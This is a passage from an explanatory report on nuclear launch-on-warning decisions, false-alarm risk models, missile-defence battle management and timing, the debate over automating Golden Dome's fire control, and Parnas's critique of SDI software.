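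NORAD's rule for crises allowed more confidence than this arithmetic justifies. According to an earlier book by Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general assessment of whether an enemy was likely to attack, and any two of these justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already count as one of the two, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough for high confidence. With the figures used here, a single satellite alarm in a crisis has only a 9% chance of being real. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained breakdown as a sign of attack.

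Nobody can measure the attack rate used in these calculations. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses a similar calculation and bases its starting probability on the record of deaths in past wars, but none of those wars began with a nuclear missile attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* focuses on the weakness of the evidence and examines how a prudent decision-maker should allow for uncertain probabilities. If the true crisis rate were one attack in 100 years instead of one in ten, two independent reports would give an attack probability of 91% instead of 99%, so one launch in eleven would be a mistake instead of one in a hundred.

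### How sure is sure enough

A commander also needs to know what probability is high enough to justify acting. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let L_false be the loss from firing at a country that has not attacked, and L_miss the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. Firing carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and waiting carries an expected loss of p × L_miss. Firing is better only if the second is larger, which gives the threshold

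p > L_false ÷ (L_false + L_miss)

L_miss is what a country loses by not launching when an attack is real, mainly the missiles destroyed in their silos and any harm that follows from having fewer missiles. It excludes the cities that the incoming warheads will destroy, because a counter-attack would not save them.

Forces that can survive an attack raise the threshold for launching on a warning, meaning how probable a real attack must be to justify firing. Suppose a mistaken launch would cause a loss of 100. If waiting through a real attack would cause the same loss, because the country would have nothing left to retaliate with, the president should fire at any probability above 50%. If submarines at sea could still retaliate and waiting would cause a loss of only 10, the threshold rises to 91%. If the loss from waiting is 1, it rises to 99%. In Blair's timetable, the American submarines begin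 firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already started to land, so they do not need the warning. But the order still has to reach them, so they raise the threshold only if leaders and communications survive too.

Under the formula, different steps also need different amounts of evidence. If bomber crews start their engines on a false alarm, the direct loss is some fuel and sleep. If they stay on the ground during a real attack, they lose the bombers. If the second loss is 10,000 times the first, crews should start engines whenever the probability of a real attack is above 0.01%, and even a single satellite alarm in normal times exceeds that threshold. Strategic Air Command's old instruction to start engines on any indication of attack was sensible by this measure, as long as the other side did not notice and respond.

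Warnings to troops abroad follow the same logic. Hayes found that the 2011 instruction allows more false reports of short-range missiles so that warnings go out faster. The instruction's term for this policy is "assured" warning. A false report mostly makes soldiers take shelter for nothing. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. Even then, according to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero.

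When there is time, a commander does better to wait than to fire or give up the chance to fire, because each extra minute may bring a radar report or reveal a fault. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) studies this choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a leader now or wait for clearer information. A president gains nothing by waiting past about minute 17, but this deadline doesn't apply if the country can safely absorb the attack.

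### Three attempts to calculate the risk

After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, several researchers tried to quantify the risk of accidental war. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, they showed how to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond because its command system had failed or the attack had destroyed part of its forces. They included the codes that unlock the weapons and a rough estimate of how many forces would survive. Their method shows how acting on sensor reports, rather than waiting for an explosion, improves a country's chance of responding to a real attack but also raises its risk of responding to a false one.

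In Wallace and colleagues' model, a false alarm is dangerous if staff have not explained it before leaders must decide. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide without launch on warning, and that both superpowers probably expected to adopt this policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's records, they estimated that a lengthy crisis under launch on warning would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack.

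The model's results depend heavily on how long alarms are assumed to last. The model treats the time needed to explain an alarm as exponentially distributed, so the share still unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time. Barrett and colleagues, who borrowed this part of the model, put the average at about three and a half minutes. Only 0.3% of alarms would then remain unexplained after 20 minutes, the time to decide if an alarm points to land-based missiles, but 40% would after three and a quarter minutes, the time to decide if it points to nearby submarines. At 149 missile display conferences a year, the median for 1977 to 1983, officers would hold about 12 in a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one outlasts the deadline is about 4% if every alarm points to land-based missiles and 99% if every alarm points to nearby submarines.

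The estimate of a 50% risk per crisis therefore depends on how many alarms seem to come from submarines. It also assumes that an unexplained alarm is enough to start a war, although an ordinary missile display conference falls far short of a president's order to fire. Even deciding when an alarm counts as "explained" is hard, since the conference of 3 June 1980 continued long after the staff were sure that the data were false.

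Barrett and colleagues modelled the human decisions explicitly with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, the usual path to a mistaken launch is that a false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference, officers escalate this to a missile attack conference, and a leader decides to fire. They multiplied the yearly rate of false alarms that lead to the first conference by the probabilities of the two later decisions. For crises, they added alarms that staff could not explain in time. They also included terrorist nuclear attacks that resemble a missile strike. They assumed that Russia's procedures work much like the American ones.

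Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. These are the resulting estimates of the yearly probability that either country launches by mistake:

| | Leaders might launch in calm times or crises | Leaders might launch only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

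The weakest input to Barrett and colleagues' risk estimate is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. For calm times they had one case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. They treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on that case, which gave an average of one in three. For crises they had no cases, so the average stayed at one in two. Few people would expect a Russian or American president to start a nuclear war in response to one in three false alarms in calm times. If the true figure were one in 100, the estimated risk in calm times would fall about thirtyfold.

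The historical record is not enough to settle the matter either. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war are enough to reject yearly risks above about 8%, but a yearly risk of 2% would still leave a 47% chance of getting through 37 years without one. They also compared their result with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of roughly 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes, but the agreement is weak support because they took their rate of crises from Hellman's work. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman sees promise in detailed models of this kind but thinks they need much more research, because methods that work for nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to deterrence.

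The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because the guess about leaders affects the results with and without each remedy. If both countries kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5%. Moving the submarines would help by giving staff more time to explain false alarms, but only if each country could convince the other that its submarines had moved.

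### Should a country keep the option?

American officers have long wanted to be able to launch on warning. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published in part by the National Security Archive, suggests that launching on warning was "the best military answer" to submarine missiles that might pin down land-based ones. Under Carter and Reagan, planners wrote the option into the American nuclear war plan.

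The main argument for launch on warning is that it deters attack. An enemy who expects to destroy a country's land-based missiles on the ground might be tempted to strike first, but would be less tempted if those missiles might be launched before the warheads arrived. General Richard Ellis of Strategic Air Command told Congress that launch on warning was useful because "the enemy cannot be certain it will not be used". On this view, the option deters an enemy even if no president ever uses it.

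The computer scientist Alan Borning argued in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that nobody could have enough confidence in computers to rely on them for such a decision, given the possible consequences of a failure. He did not claim that warning computers were bound to fail. The dangerous faults lie in situations that designers did not think to test. In the 1960 false alarm over the Moon, NORAD's system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty because nobody had considered the Moon when specifying how the system should behave. A mathematical proof that the program met its specification would not have helped, since the specification itself was incomplete.

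Routine use exposes such faults only under routine conditions. As far as Borning could tell, the American and Soviet command systems had never operated while both sides were on high alert, and no government would create a series of nuclear crises to test them. He thought a country that adopted launch on warning would almost certainly switch it on only in a crisis. By doing so, the country would admit that it did not fully trust its warning system, and it would hand control to that system when caution mattered most.

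He also worried that each side would react to the other's precautions. If Soviet sensors had detected a hundred American bombers starting their engines, Soviet commanders might have raised their own alert, which American sensors could then have detected. In a crisis, a precaution can therefore do more harm than wasting fuel. Unrelated events can also seem to form a pattern. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The four reports looked like strong evidence because everyone reading them expected war.

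The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a more careful version of launch on warning, for use only if American submarines became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites warned of an attack, the United States would launch about 50 unarmed land-based missiles, then arm them in flight by coded command. Garwin calculated that random noise was extremely unlikely to produce a valid code. Borning accepted this calculation but was more concerned that the plan no longer required radar to confirm the warning, and that Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles coming could not have known they were unarmed.

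The disagreement is partly about which risk to reduce. A Hudson Institute study describes a tension between preventing deliberate nuclear use and preventing nuclear accidents, because a measure against one can affect the other. Garwin's condition suggests a way to weigh them. As long as submarines can retaliate, an attacker gains little by destroying silos, so launch on warning adds little to deterrence and the threshold for using it is very high. If the submarines or the means of sending them orders became vulnerable, the military case for launch on warning would be stronger, but the warning system would be no more reliable.

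It is hard to keep launch on warning as an option without meaning to use it, because the option is believable only with fast procedures, practised crews and a plan that assumes a quick decision. Blair told Congress in the 1980s that the United States was in practice "operationally geared for launch on warning", whatever its stated policy. One alternative he proposed was to withhold any nuclear response for 24 hours after an attack. Borning said the obvious question was whether the command system could survive that long.

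### Artificial intelligence in warning and command

Borning raised concerns in 1987 about data fusion, in which software merges reports from many sensors into one picture. As the amount of data grows and the time available shrinks, people have less chance to check the result, and the software usually provides no warning when a situation is beyond its limits. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do much more of this work, but governments have made their clearest promises about the later decision to fire.

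In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verifying compliance. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. None of these texts rules out using AI to interpret sensor data, provided people remain in charge.

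Such AI could make false alarms less dangerous by helping staff explain them sooner. In the exponential model, halving the average time taken to explain an alarm from 3.5 to 1.75 minutes would cut the share still unexplained after 3.25 minutes from 40% to 16%. But AI could also make false alarms more convincing. If one system interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single mistake can produce two matching reports, and their value as evidence falls towards the value in the bottom row of the table of shared faults.

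Testing would not easily reveal how far the system's reliability had dropped. No country has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test the system on simulated attacks and peacetime launches. A system that performed well in those tests might still misclassify an unusual event in a crisis.

People currently do some of the cross-checking. Hayes infers that American warning centres use "walkers", staff who move between consoles and compare what different systems show, and regards them as a forerunner of AI support. He also notes that the same satellites and ground stations serve both the fast warnings to troops abroad and the stricter warnings of an attack on North America, so a fault there could affect both. If an AI system takes over the comparison, officers will still need at least one line of sensor data that bypasses it, like the direct lines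 that showed that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false.

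## How a missile defence decides to fire, and how little time it has

In Blair's timetable for a nuclear attack, the president has at most seven minutes to think. A defence that tries to hit a missile while its engines are still burning has far less time, because it must launch interceptors about a minute after the missile takes off. Before and after the launch, software and staff carry out battle management, which means tracking targets, assigning weapons to them and checking the results. Computers do much of this because people are too slow, so armed forces must choose which steps should still wait for a person.

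### From detections to targets

Radars and infrared satellites produce a stream of separate detections. Software has to work out which of them come from the same object and join them into a track. It compares each new detection with the predicted position of each known object and adds it to the track that fits best. If no track fits, it starts a new one.

Objects that fly close together are hard to track separately. If the software merges two missiles into one track, nobody fires at the second missile. If two radars follow the same missile and the software fails to match their reports, the screen shows two missiles, and the defence wastes interceptors on one that does not exist. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, was looking for new software partly because existing tools struggled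 to separate closely spaced objects.

The next step is to predict where each object will go. Once a missile's engines have stopped, gravity alone shapes its path through space, so an accurate track gives an accurate prediction. But an error of ten metres a second in the estimated speed puts the prediction about six kilometres out after ten minutes, so the radars have to keep tracking the missile and the interceptor has to correct its course. Prediction is much harder while the engines burn because the missile can still turn, and one that sets off towards Boston could veer towards Alaska.

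The defence also has to pick out the warhead, or else fire at every object that might be one. According to the American Physical Society panel, GMD crews would fire four or five interceptors at each such object. With 44 interceptors, they could engage at most 11 objects, so a single missile that released its warhead among ten convincing decoy balloons could use up the whole stock. One of the two radars that specialise in telling warheads from decoys sits on a floating platform. It has to be in the right place before the attack, and its field of view is too narrow to observe several missiles at once.

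### Sharing out the interceptors

When there are several targets, software works out which interceptor should go to which. Engineers call this weapon assignment, and they usually write it as a formula:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the value of target i, meaning the loss if it gets through. The chance that interceptor j destroys target i is pᵢⱼ. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor j goes to target i and 0 otherwise, and each interceptor can go to only one target. Multiplying the terms (1 − pᵢⱼ) for every interceptor sent to a target gives the chance that the target survives them all. The best assignment has the smallest total expected loss across all targets.

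Suppose missile A is heading for a city and missile B for an air base. Planners have valued the loss of the city at 100 and the loss of the air base at 50. The defence has three interceptors, each with a 60% chance of destroying either missile.

| Interceptors at A | Interceptors at B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.4 | 50 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
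| 1 | 2 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| 0 | 3 | 100 | 3.2 | 103.2 |

The best choice is to send two interceptors at A and one at B. If three batteries each chose the most valuable target without coordinating, all three would fire at A and the expected loss would rise from 36 to 56.4. This is the main argument for putting the batteries under one command system.

The best plan also depends on the value assigned to each defended site. If planners had valued the air base at less than 16, the best plan would fire all three interceptors at A and leave the base undefended. Whoever enters these values helps decide whom to protect, possibly years before an attack.

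In practice, interceptors differ in which targets they can reach, which makes the problem harder. Suppose the third interceptor can reach only B, and the second has a 65% chance against B but still 60% against A. A program that always picks the most useful next shot sends the first interceptor to A and the second to B. The third must then also go to B, and the expected loss is 47. Sending the first two to A and the third to B reduces the expected loss to 36. A computer can easily try all eight ways of assigning three interceptors to two targets. With 20 interceptors and ten targets there are 10²⁰ ways, so the software has to look for a good assignment without trying them all.

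The formula treats every target as real, although planners can correct for this by multiplying each value by the probability that the object is a warhead. It assigns no value to interceptors saved for a second wave, and it assumes that interceptors fail independently.

### Authorising fire and checking the kill

After the software proposes an assignment, a person or a machine must authorise it. In a midcourse defence such as GMD, a crew has minutes to do this. Firing four interceptors at a false track would waste about $280 million and nearly a tenth of the stock.

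After an attempted intercept, the crew has to find out whether it worked. If they find out quickly enough, they can save interceptors by using shoot-look-shoot, in which they fire, check the target, and fire again only if it has survived. No GMD test has included this method, according to the American Physical Society panel. If GMD's sensors cannot confirm a kill, the crew has to decide how many interceptors to launch before seeing what the first one does.

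### The time budget in the boost phase

A defence that hits the missile in its boost phase has very little time, but it can avoid most of the discrimination problem, because the warhead is still attached and the missile has usually not yet released any decoys.

The American Physical Society panel worked out a time budget for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. The important moment is when the computers have a firing solution, meaning enough data on the missile's path to aim an interceptor at it. Decision time is any delay the defence allows, after first estimating the path, for somebody to judge whether to fire. The first three rows give times since the missile's launch, and subtracting these times gives the fourth and fifth rows.

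| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| A firing solution exists | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Latest useful intercept | 260 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Time left for the interceptor's flight | 195 seconds | 100 seconds |
| The same, after 30 seconds of decision time | 165 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Reach lost by a 5 km/s interceptor | about 120 km | about 135 km |

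The intercept deadlines come from the panel's models of the missiles. A Hwasong-15 hit within 260 seconds of launch could not deliver its warhead to Alaska, the American north-east or the West Coast. The defence would have to hit a Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds to protect Boston, and sooner to protect Alaska.

At full speed, an interceptor covers 150 kilometres in 30 seconds. A delay of that length reduces its reach by slightly less, because part of its flight is upwards. Losing even 120 kilometres matters because there are few safe places to fire from. Ships or drones carrying interceptors would have to wait east of North Korea, on or above the sea and outside the range of its defences. Their interceptors would then have to chase the missile from behind as it flew inland over China.

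If those defences reach 100 kilometres out to sea, a 5 km/s interceptor could catch a Hwasong-15 heading for Boston from a strip of water beyond them, but only if it is fired with no time allowed for a decision. If they reach 200 kilometres, that strip almost disappears. Some Hwasong-15 launches towards the Midwest or the West Coast would leave time for a decision, but the panel did not expect North Korea to choose the paths easiest to defend against.

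No ship position would let an interceptor stop a Hwasong-18 fired at Boston from the site the panel studied, even if the interceptor were launched immediately. If the missile were fired at Los Angeles and North Korea's defences reached only 100 kilometres, a ship could launch a successful intercept from a very small area of sea, but no such area remains if 30 seconds are allowed for the decision to fire.

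The panel accepted that more sensors and machine learning could speed up both the estimate of the target's path and the decision to fire, but nobody had yet measured by how much. An earlier National Academies study found that launching before a firing solution exists was counterproductive.

### What thirty seconds cost in orbit

Interceptors on satellites avoid the problem of finding a safe place to wait. However, each satellite keeps circling the Earth and spends most of its time out of range of North Korea, so the defender needs a great many of them to have one in range at any moment. The American Physical Society panel estimated these minimum numbers:

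| Attack | Fired almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s in quick succession | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s in quick succession | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures. They also allow intercepts as late as 285 seconds for the Hwasong-15 and 165 seconds for the Hwasong-18, later than in the time budget for interceptors at sea. With those deadlines, the system would not protect Alaska or cities in the northern United States.

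A delay reduces an interceptor's reach much more against the solid-fuelled missile because it takes up a larger share of the interceptor's flight time. The area that one interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so one with two thirds of the reach covers four ninths of the area. The rise in the number of interceptors needed from 1,600 to 3,600 corresponds to roughly that loss. For the Hwasong-15, the rise from 400 to 500 corresponds to losing only about a tenth of the reach.

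The panel's estimates imply a cost of roughly $20 million to $32 million for each interceptor in orbit. Allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire at a single Hwasong-15 would therefore cost another $2 billion to $3 billion, and at a single Hwasong-18 another $40 billion to $65 billion. Cheaper commercial launches and satellites might cut these costs by a factor of ten or more, although the panel was unsure whether a military system could achieve such savings without becoming less reliable. If it could, the United States could afford more interceptors, which would give people more time to decide.

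### Firing by mistake over China or Russia

For many North Korean launch sites, a boost-phase defence would have to hit the missile hundreds of kilometres inside China. It would send at least several interceptors, and perhaps dozens, over Chinese territory. The American Physical Society panel pointed out that their last stages, and any kill vehicles that missed, would come down in China or Russia. If the alarm were false, the United States would have fired a volley of rockets over a nuclear power with no missile to intercept. Chinese or Russian officers would then have only minutes to judge what the rockets were. In 1995 a single research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews even though it was flying away from Russia.

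Such an alarm can come from a working sensor. Every intercontinental missile that North Korea has launched was a test, and a rocket carrying a satellite can also look much like a missile in its first minute of flight. The panel said staff can use decision time to judge whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other missile or a deliberate fake, to check whether the defence is working properly, and to get a better estimate of the object's path. An automatic system has to do all this with the 15 to 20 seconds of data between the first detection and the firing solution.

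The threshold formula for launching nuclear missiles applies here too. If firing by mistake would do a hundredth of the harm of letting a warhead through, the defence should fire whenever the probability of a real attack is above about 1%. That threshold may be reasonable for an interceptor over the open ocean. Over China, a mistake could start a war, and if that would be as bad as losing a city to the warhead, the threshold rises to 50%. A system that fired on every suspicious launch in peacetime would be wrong nearly every time, so its owners would have to keep it switched off until they expected an attack.

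A correct decision to fire can also harm countries under the missile's path. An interceptor may stop the missile's engines without destroying its warhead, which could then fall short of its target and explode in China, Russia or Canada. The panel noted that this might be impossible to prevent, though the warhead would probably land where few people live.

### What Golden Dome's designers plan

President Donald Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. But the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, said in September 2026 that it was giving priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and decapitation, a surprise strike on the country's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage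 due by 2028 will link existing weapons and sensors, and a second, due by 2035, will add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

Twelve companies had passed ground tests of space-based interceptors by August 2026, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. Guetlein put the cost of the programme at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the whole order. The Pentagon has refused to brief the office on its design, so the two estimates may be for quite different systems.

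Guetlein told senators in April 2026 that the new command system would be a "glue layer" connecting older command systems machine to machine (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). Weapons built to fight abroad have to work on their own, each with its own radar and crew. At home, he said, the military could network and automate them, and use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret more data and improve aim. Eleven companies were building the system at the time, though DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) later put the number at nine. The first large tests, in mid-2026, concentrated on this software and its links between sensors and weapons.

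A common layer should prevent three batteries from all firing at the same missile, as in the example above. It also adds a possible common-cause failure, because a bad track could reach every weapon at once, as the simulated attack of 1979 reached every command post. Guetlein told the senators that the design had no single point of failure and that parts of it could work while disconnected. That protects against a broken link, but it leaves open whether a disconnected battery should rely on the last data it received.

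Briefing slides for companies in August 2025 mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain how it would work in practice, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). One person who attended said AI was wanted because the number of missiles could grow from a dozen to hundreds, and each would leave little time to respond. The armed services still coordinate much of their work by hand. Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed moving people from in the loop to on the loop, with software recommending intercepts, and cutting the number of people needed from a dozen to two.

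Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that massed or hypersonic attacks leave so little time that command systems must decide without any human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The boost-phase figures support this for solid-fuelled missiles, but not for a small midcourse attack, which leaves a crew several minutes.

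According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), the army planned to list what operators do at each terminal in a fire-control centre or at a launcher, and then identify the data behind each task. This order is sensible, but the list could easily omit unwritten checks. In 1979 and 1980, officers identified false attack warnings by noticing that two sets of data disagreed.

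The Defense Innovation Unit is looking for software for the earlier step of identifying missiles. The software must combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports, and show results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. Five seconds is a third of the time between detecting a Hwasong-18 and having a firing solution. The alerts must include confidence scores, and Peck reports that they should be able to support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated process.

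A confidence score must be accurate to be useful for deciding whether to fire. Of all the alerts scored at 90%, about nine in ten should be real. Developers can check this for test launches but not for nuclear attacks. The buyer would still have to decide what score is high enough to fire.

### Who sets the level of automation?

On 14 September 2026 Guetlein said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more ..." Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, compare this to a slider and object that nobody has said who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and which it must refuse. They also ask what happens if a track could be either a launch or debris, or if an enemy has learned what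 moves the slider.

Gopalaswamy and Dant work in the defence industry and support the programme, including its space-based interceptors and rapid schedule. They also want the government to pay an independent contractor to build the decision software, so they are partly arguing for more work for companies in their field. Their question is still a good one, and Guetlein does not answer it in his public description, although the Pentagon keeps the design secret and may have written rules that it has not published.

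A defence can fail even after it detects a drone. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them, but could not tell what they were for, and nobody there had the authority to act. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. More automation alone would not have solved the problem at Langley, because a machine also needs authority to act.

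There is a reasonable case for raising the level of automation in a crisis. An attack is more likely then, so the same sensor reports are stronger evidence of one, and a large attack would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. But a mistake is also more dangerous then. Borning's objection to launch on warning applies here too, because the system would take over under conditions in which it had never operated. An enemy could also fire cheap rockets to push the system into automatic mode, then send decoys to draw its interceptors.

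The rules may spread beyond their original purpose. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that Golden Dome's command system could later move to American forces overseas. Patriot inherited its automatic logic from Safeguard in much the same way.

### Approval, veto or rules written in advance

A government can keep control of the decision to fire in three main ways:

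| | If nobody acts during the attack | Effect on the interceptor's flight time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | No shot | Loses every second the person takes | Missiles get through when the attack is fast or large |
| A person can veto a shot | The system fires | None, if it fires while the person is still checking | The person may not spot a mistake in time |
| Rules written in advance | The system fires if the conditions are met | None | Nobody foresaw the situation |

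Approving each shot separately works best against a few missiles in midcourse flight, but quickly becomes impractical as the numbers grow. A crew with 30 seconds to approve 20 interceptors against ten missiles would have 1.5 seconds per interceptor. A commander could instead approve the whole plan at once. People would then judge whether the attack is real, and the software would assign interceptors to missiles.

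A person has more time to veto an intercept if the veto still works after launch. An interceptor fired as soon as a firing solution exists flies for up to 195 seconds against a Hwasong-15 and up to 100 seconds against a Hwasong-18. If it could reliably receive an order to break off, a person could spend part of that flight checking the alarm without reducing the interceptor's reach. Garwin's plan to arm nuclear missiles in flight used the same idea. Even if the intercept were called off, China would still detect the rockets, and they would still come down somewhere.

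Writing the firing rules in advance lets people make the decision when they have time to think. A rule might allow the system to fire only at missiles rising from certain areas, on paths towards the United States, after the president has declared an alert. Each extra condition prevents some mistakes but also lets some attacks through. If the rule requires radar to confirm the satellites' report, for example, the system will not fire at a missile that no radar has yet detected.

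Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's Home Front Command as a model. It warns the public automatically within seconds of a radar detection, under rules it wrote beforehand. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those rules control only warnings, and a false one sends people to a shelter for nothing. Israel has also been able to refine its rules over thousands of real launches, experience that the operators of Golden Dome's space-based interceptors will not have.

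When a system fires according to rules, someone has to be accountable for those rules. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, an essay about automated military space systems, argues that when systems act at machine speed, governance consists of whatever people specified before the crisis. It calls for a named official who can override the system, and for software that records its observations and confidence, the options it considered and their scores, and the model version in use. Investigators could use these records to tell whether the sensors, the software or the rule was at fault for a mistaken shot, though the records could not prevent one.

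Golden Dome's first priority, stopping a decapitation strike, makes it especially hard to rely on approval during an attack. The leaders who might authorise the defence are the targets, and they may be dead or out of contact before anyone can ask them. The president would therefore have to delegate the authority to fire beforehand, either to officers outside the capital or to the system itself. Officers could still judge an alarm if the missiles took several minutes to arrive. For interceptors that must be fired within a minute of the enemy's launch, the president would have to approve the firing conditions before the attack began.

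## The Strategic Defense Initiative and software that cannot be tried in battle

A president who approves firing rules in advance has to trust the software that will carry them out. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued about whether anyone could trust the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned US defence against thousands of Soviet missiles. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a Pentagon panel on the system's computers in June 1985 because he thought nobody could ever know whether the software would work.

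### What Reagan asked for and what the programme planned

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) asked Americans to imagine living in safety without relying on the threat of instant retaliation. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He expected the work to take decades and promised to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime. He also admitted that missile defences combined with offensive missiles could look aggressive.

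The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) in 1984, and by 1987 it had a plan in three stages. Congress asked its technical advisers whether the plan was feasible, including the software. They answered in the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), which gives these dates as very optimistic estimates:

| Stage | Dates | Main new weapons and sensors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
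| First | 1995–2000 | Hundreds of satellites with about ten small interceptors each, and thousands of interceptors on the ground | Make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out |
| Second | 2000–2010 | Thousands of interceptor satellites, and particle beams to tell warheads from decoys | Prevent the destruction of many military targets |
| Third | 2005–2015 | Lasers on the ground, aimed by mirrors in orbit | Eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles |

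The first stage of the Strategic Defense Initiative might have stopped anything from a few warheads to a modest fraction of a Soviet attack. People would have set the alert level and switched the system on. After that, software would have tracked hundreds of thousands of objects and chosen how to attack thousands of them, with little or no human help.

The Soviet Union collapsed before the United States built any of this, so the programme ended without settling the argument about its software. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards small attacks from any country. Lang (2018) recounts in *SMDC History* that Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the end of the "Star Wars" era on 13 May 1993. Aspin gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) put the total cost at $30.4 billion, including about $5 billion for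 system analysis and battle management.

### Parnas's argument

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays that Parnas had sent with his resignation. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research in general. He based his case against the Strategic Defense Initiative on six difficulties.

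Software has too many possible states to test them all, and its behaviour can change abruptly from one state to the next. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the strain. A program that works with 127 targets and with 129 may crash with 128. Computer hardware also has a huge number of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test one copy completely. Software seldom has such repetition. If a program's behaviour depends on only 100 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

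The designers would also not know what the system would have to shoot at. Fire-control software contains assumptions about its targets, which determine how it recognises them, how often it takes measurements and which signals it discards as noise. The Soviet Union could keep the details of its warheads and decoys secret and change some of those details on the day of the battle.

The enemy would attack the network too. Parnas had seen software keep working after losing some of its equipment only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack on the satellites.

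Nobody could test the Strategic Defense Initiative's missile defence system under realistic conditions. After even a minor change to a military aircraft's software, crews test it on the ground and then in flights that closely imitate battle, yet some errors still appear only in combat.

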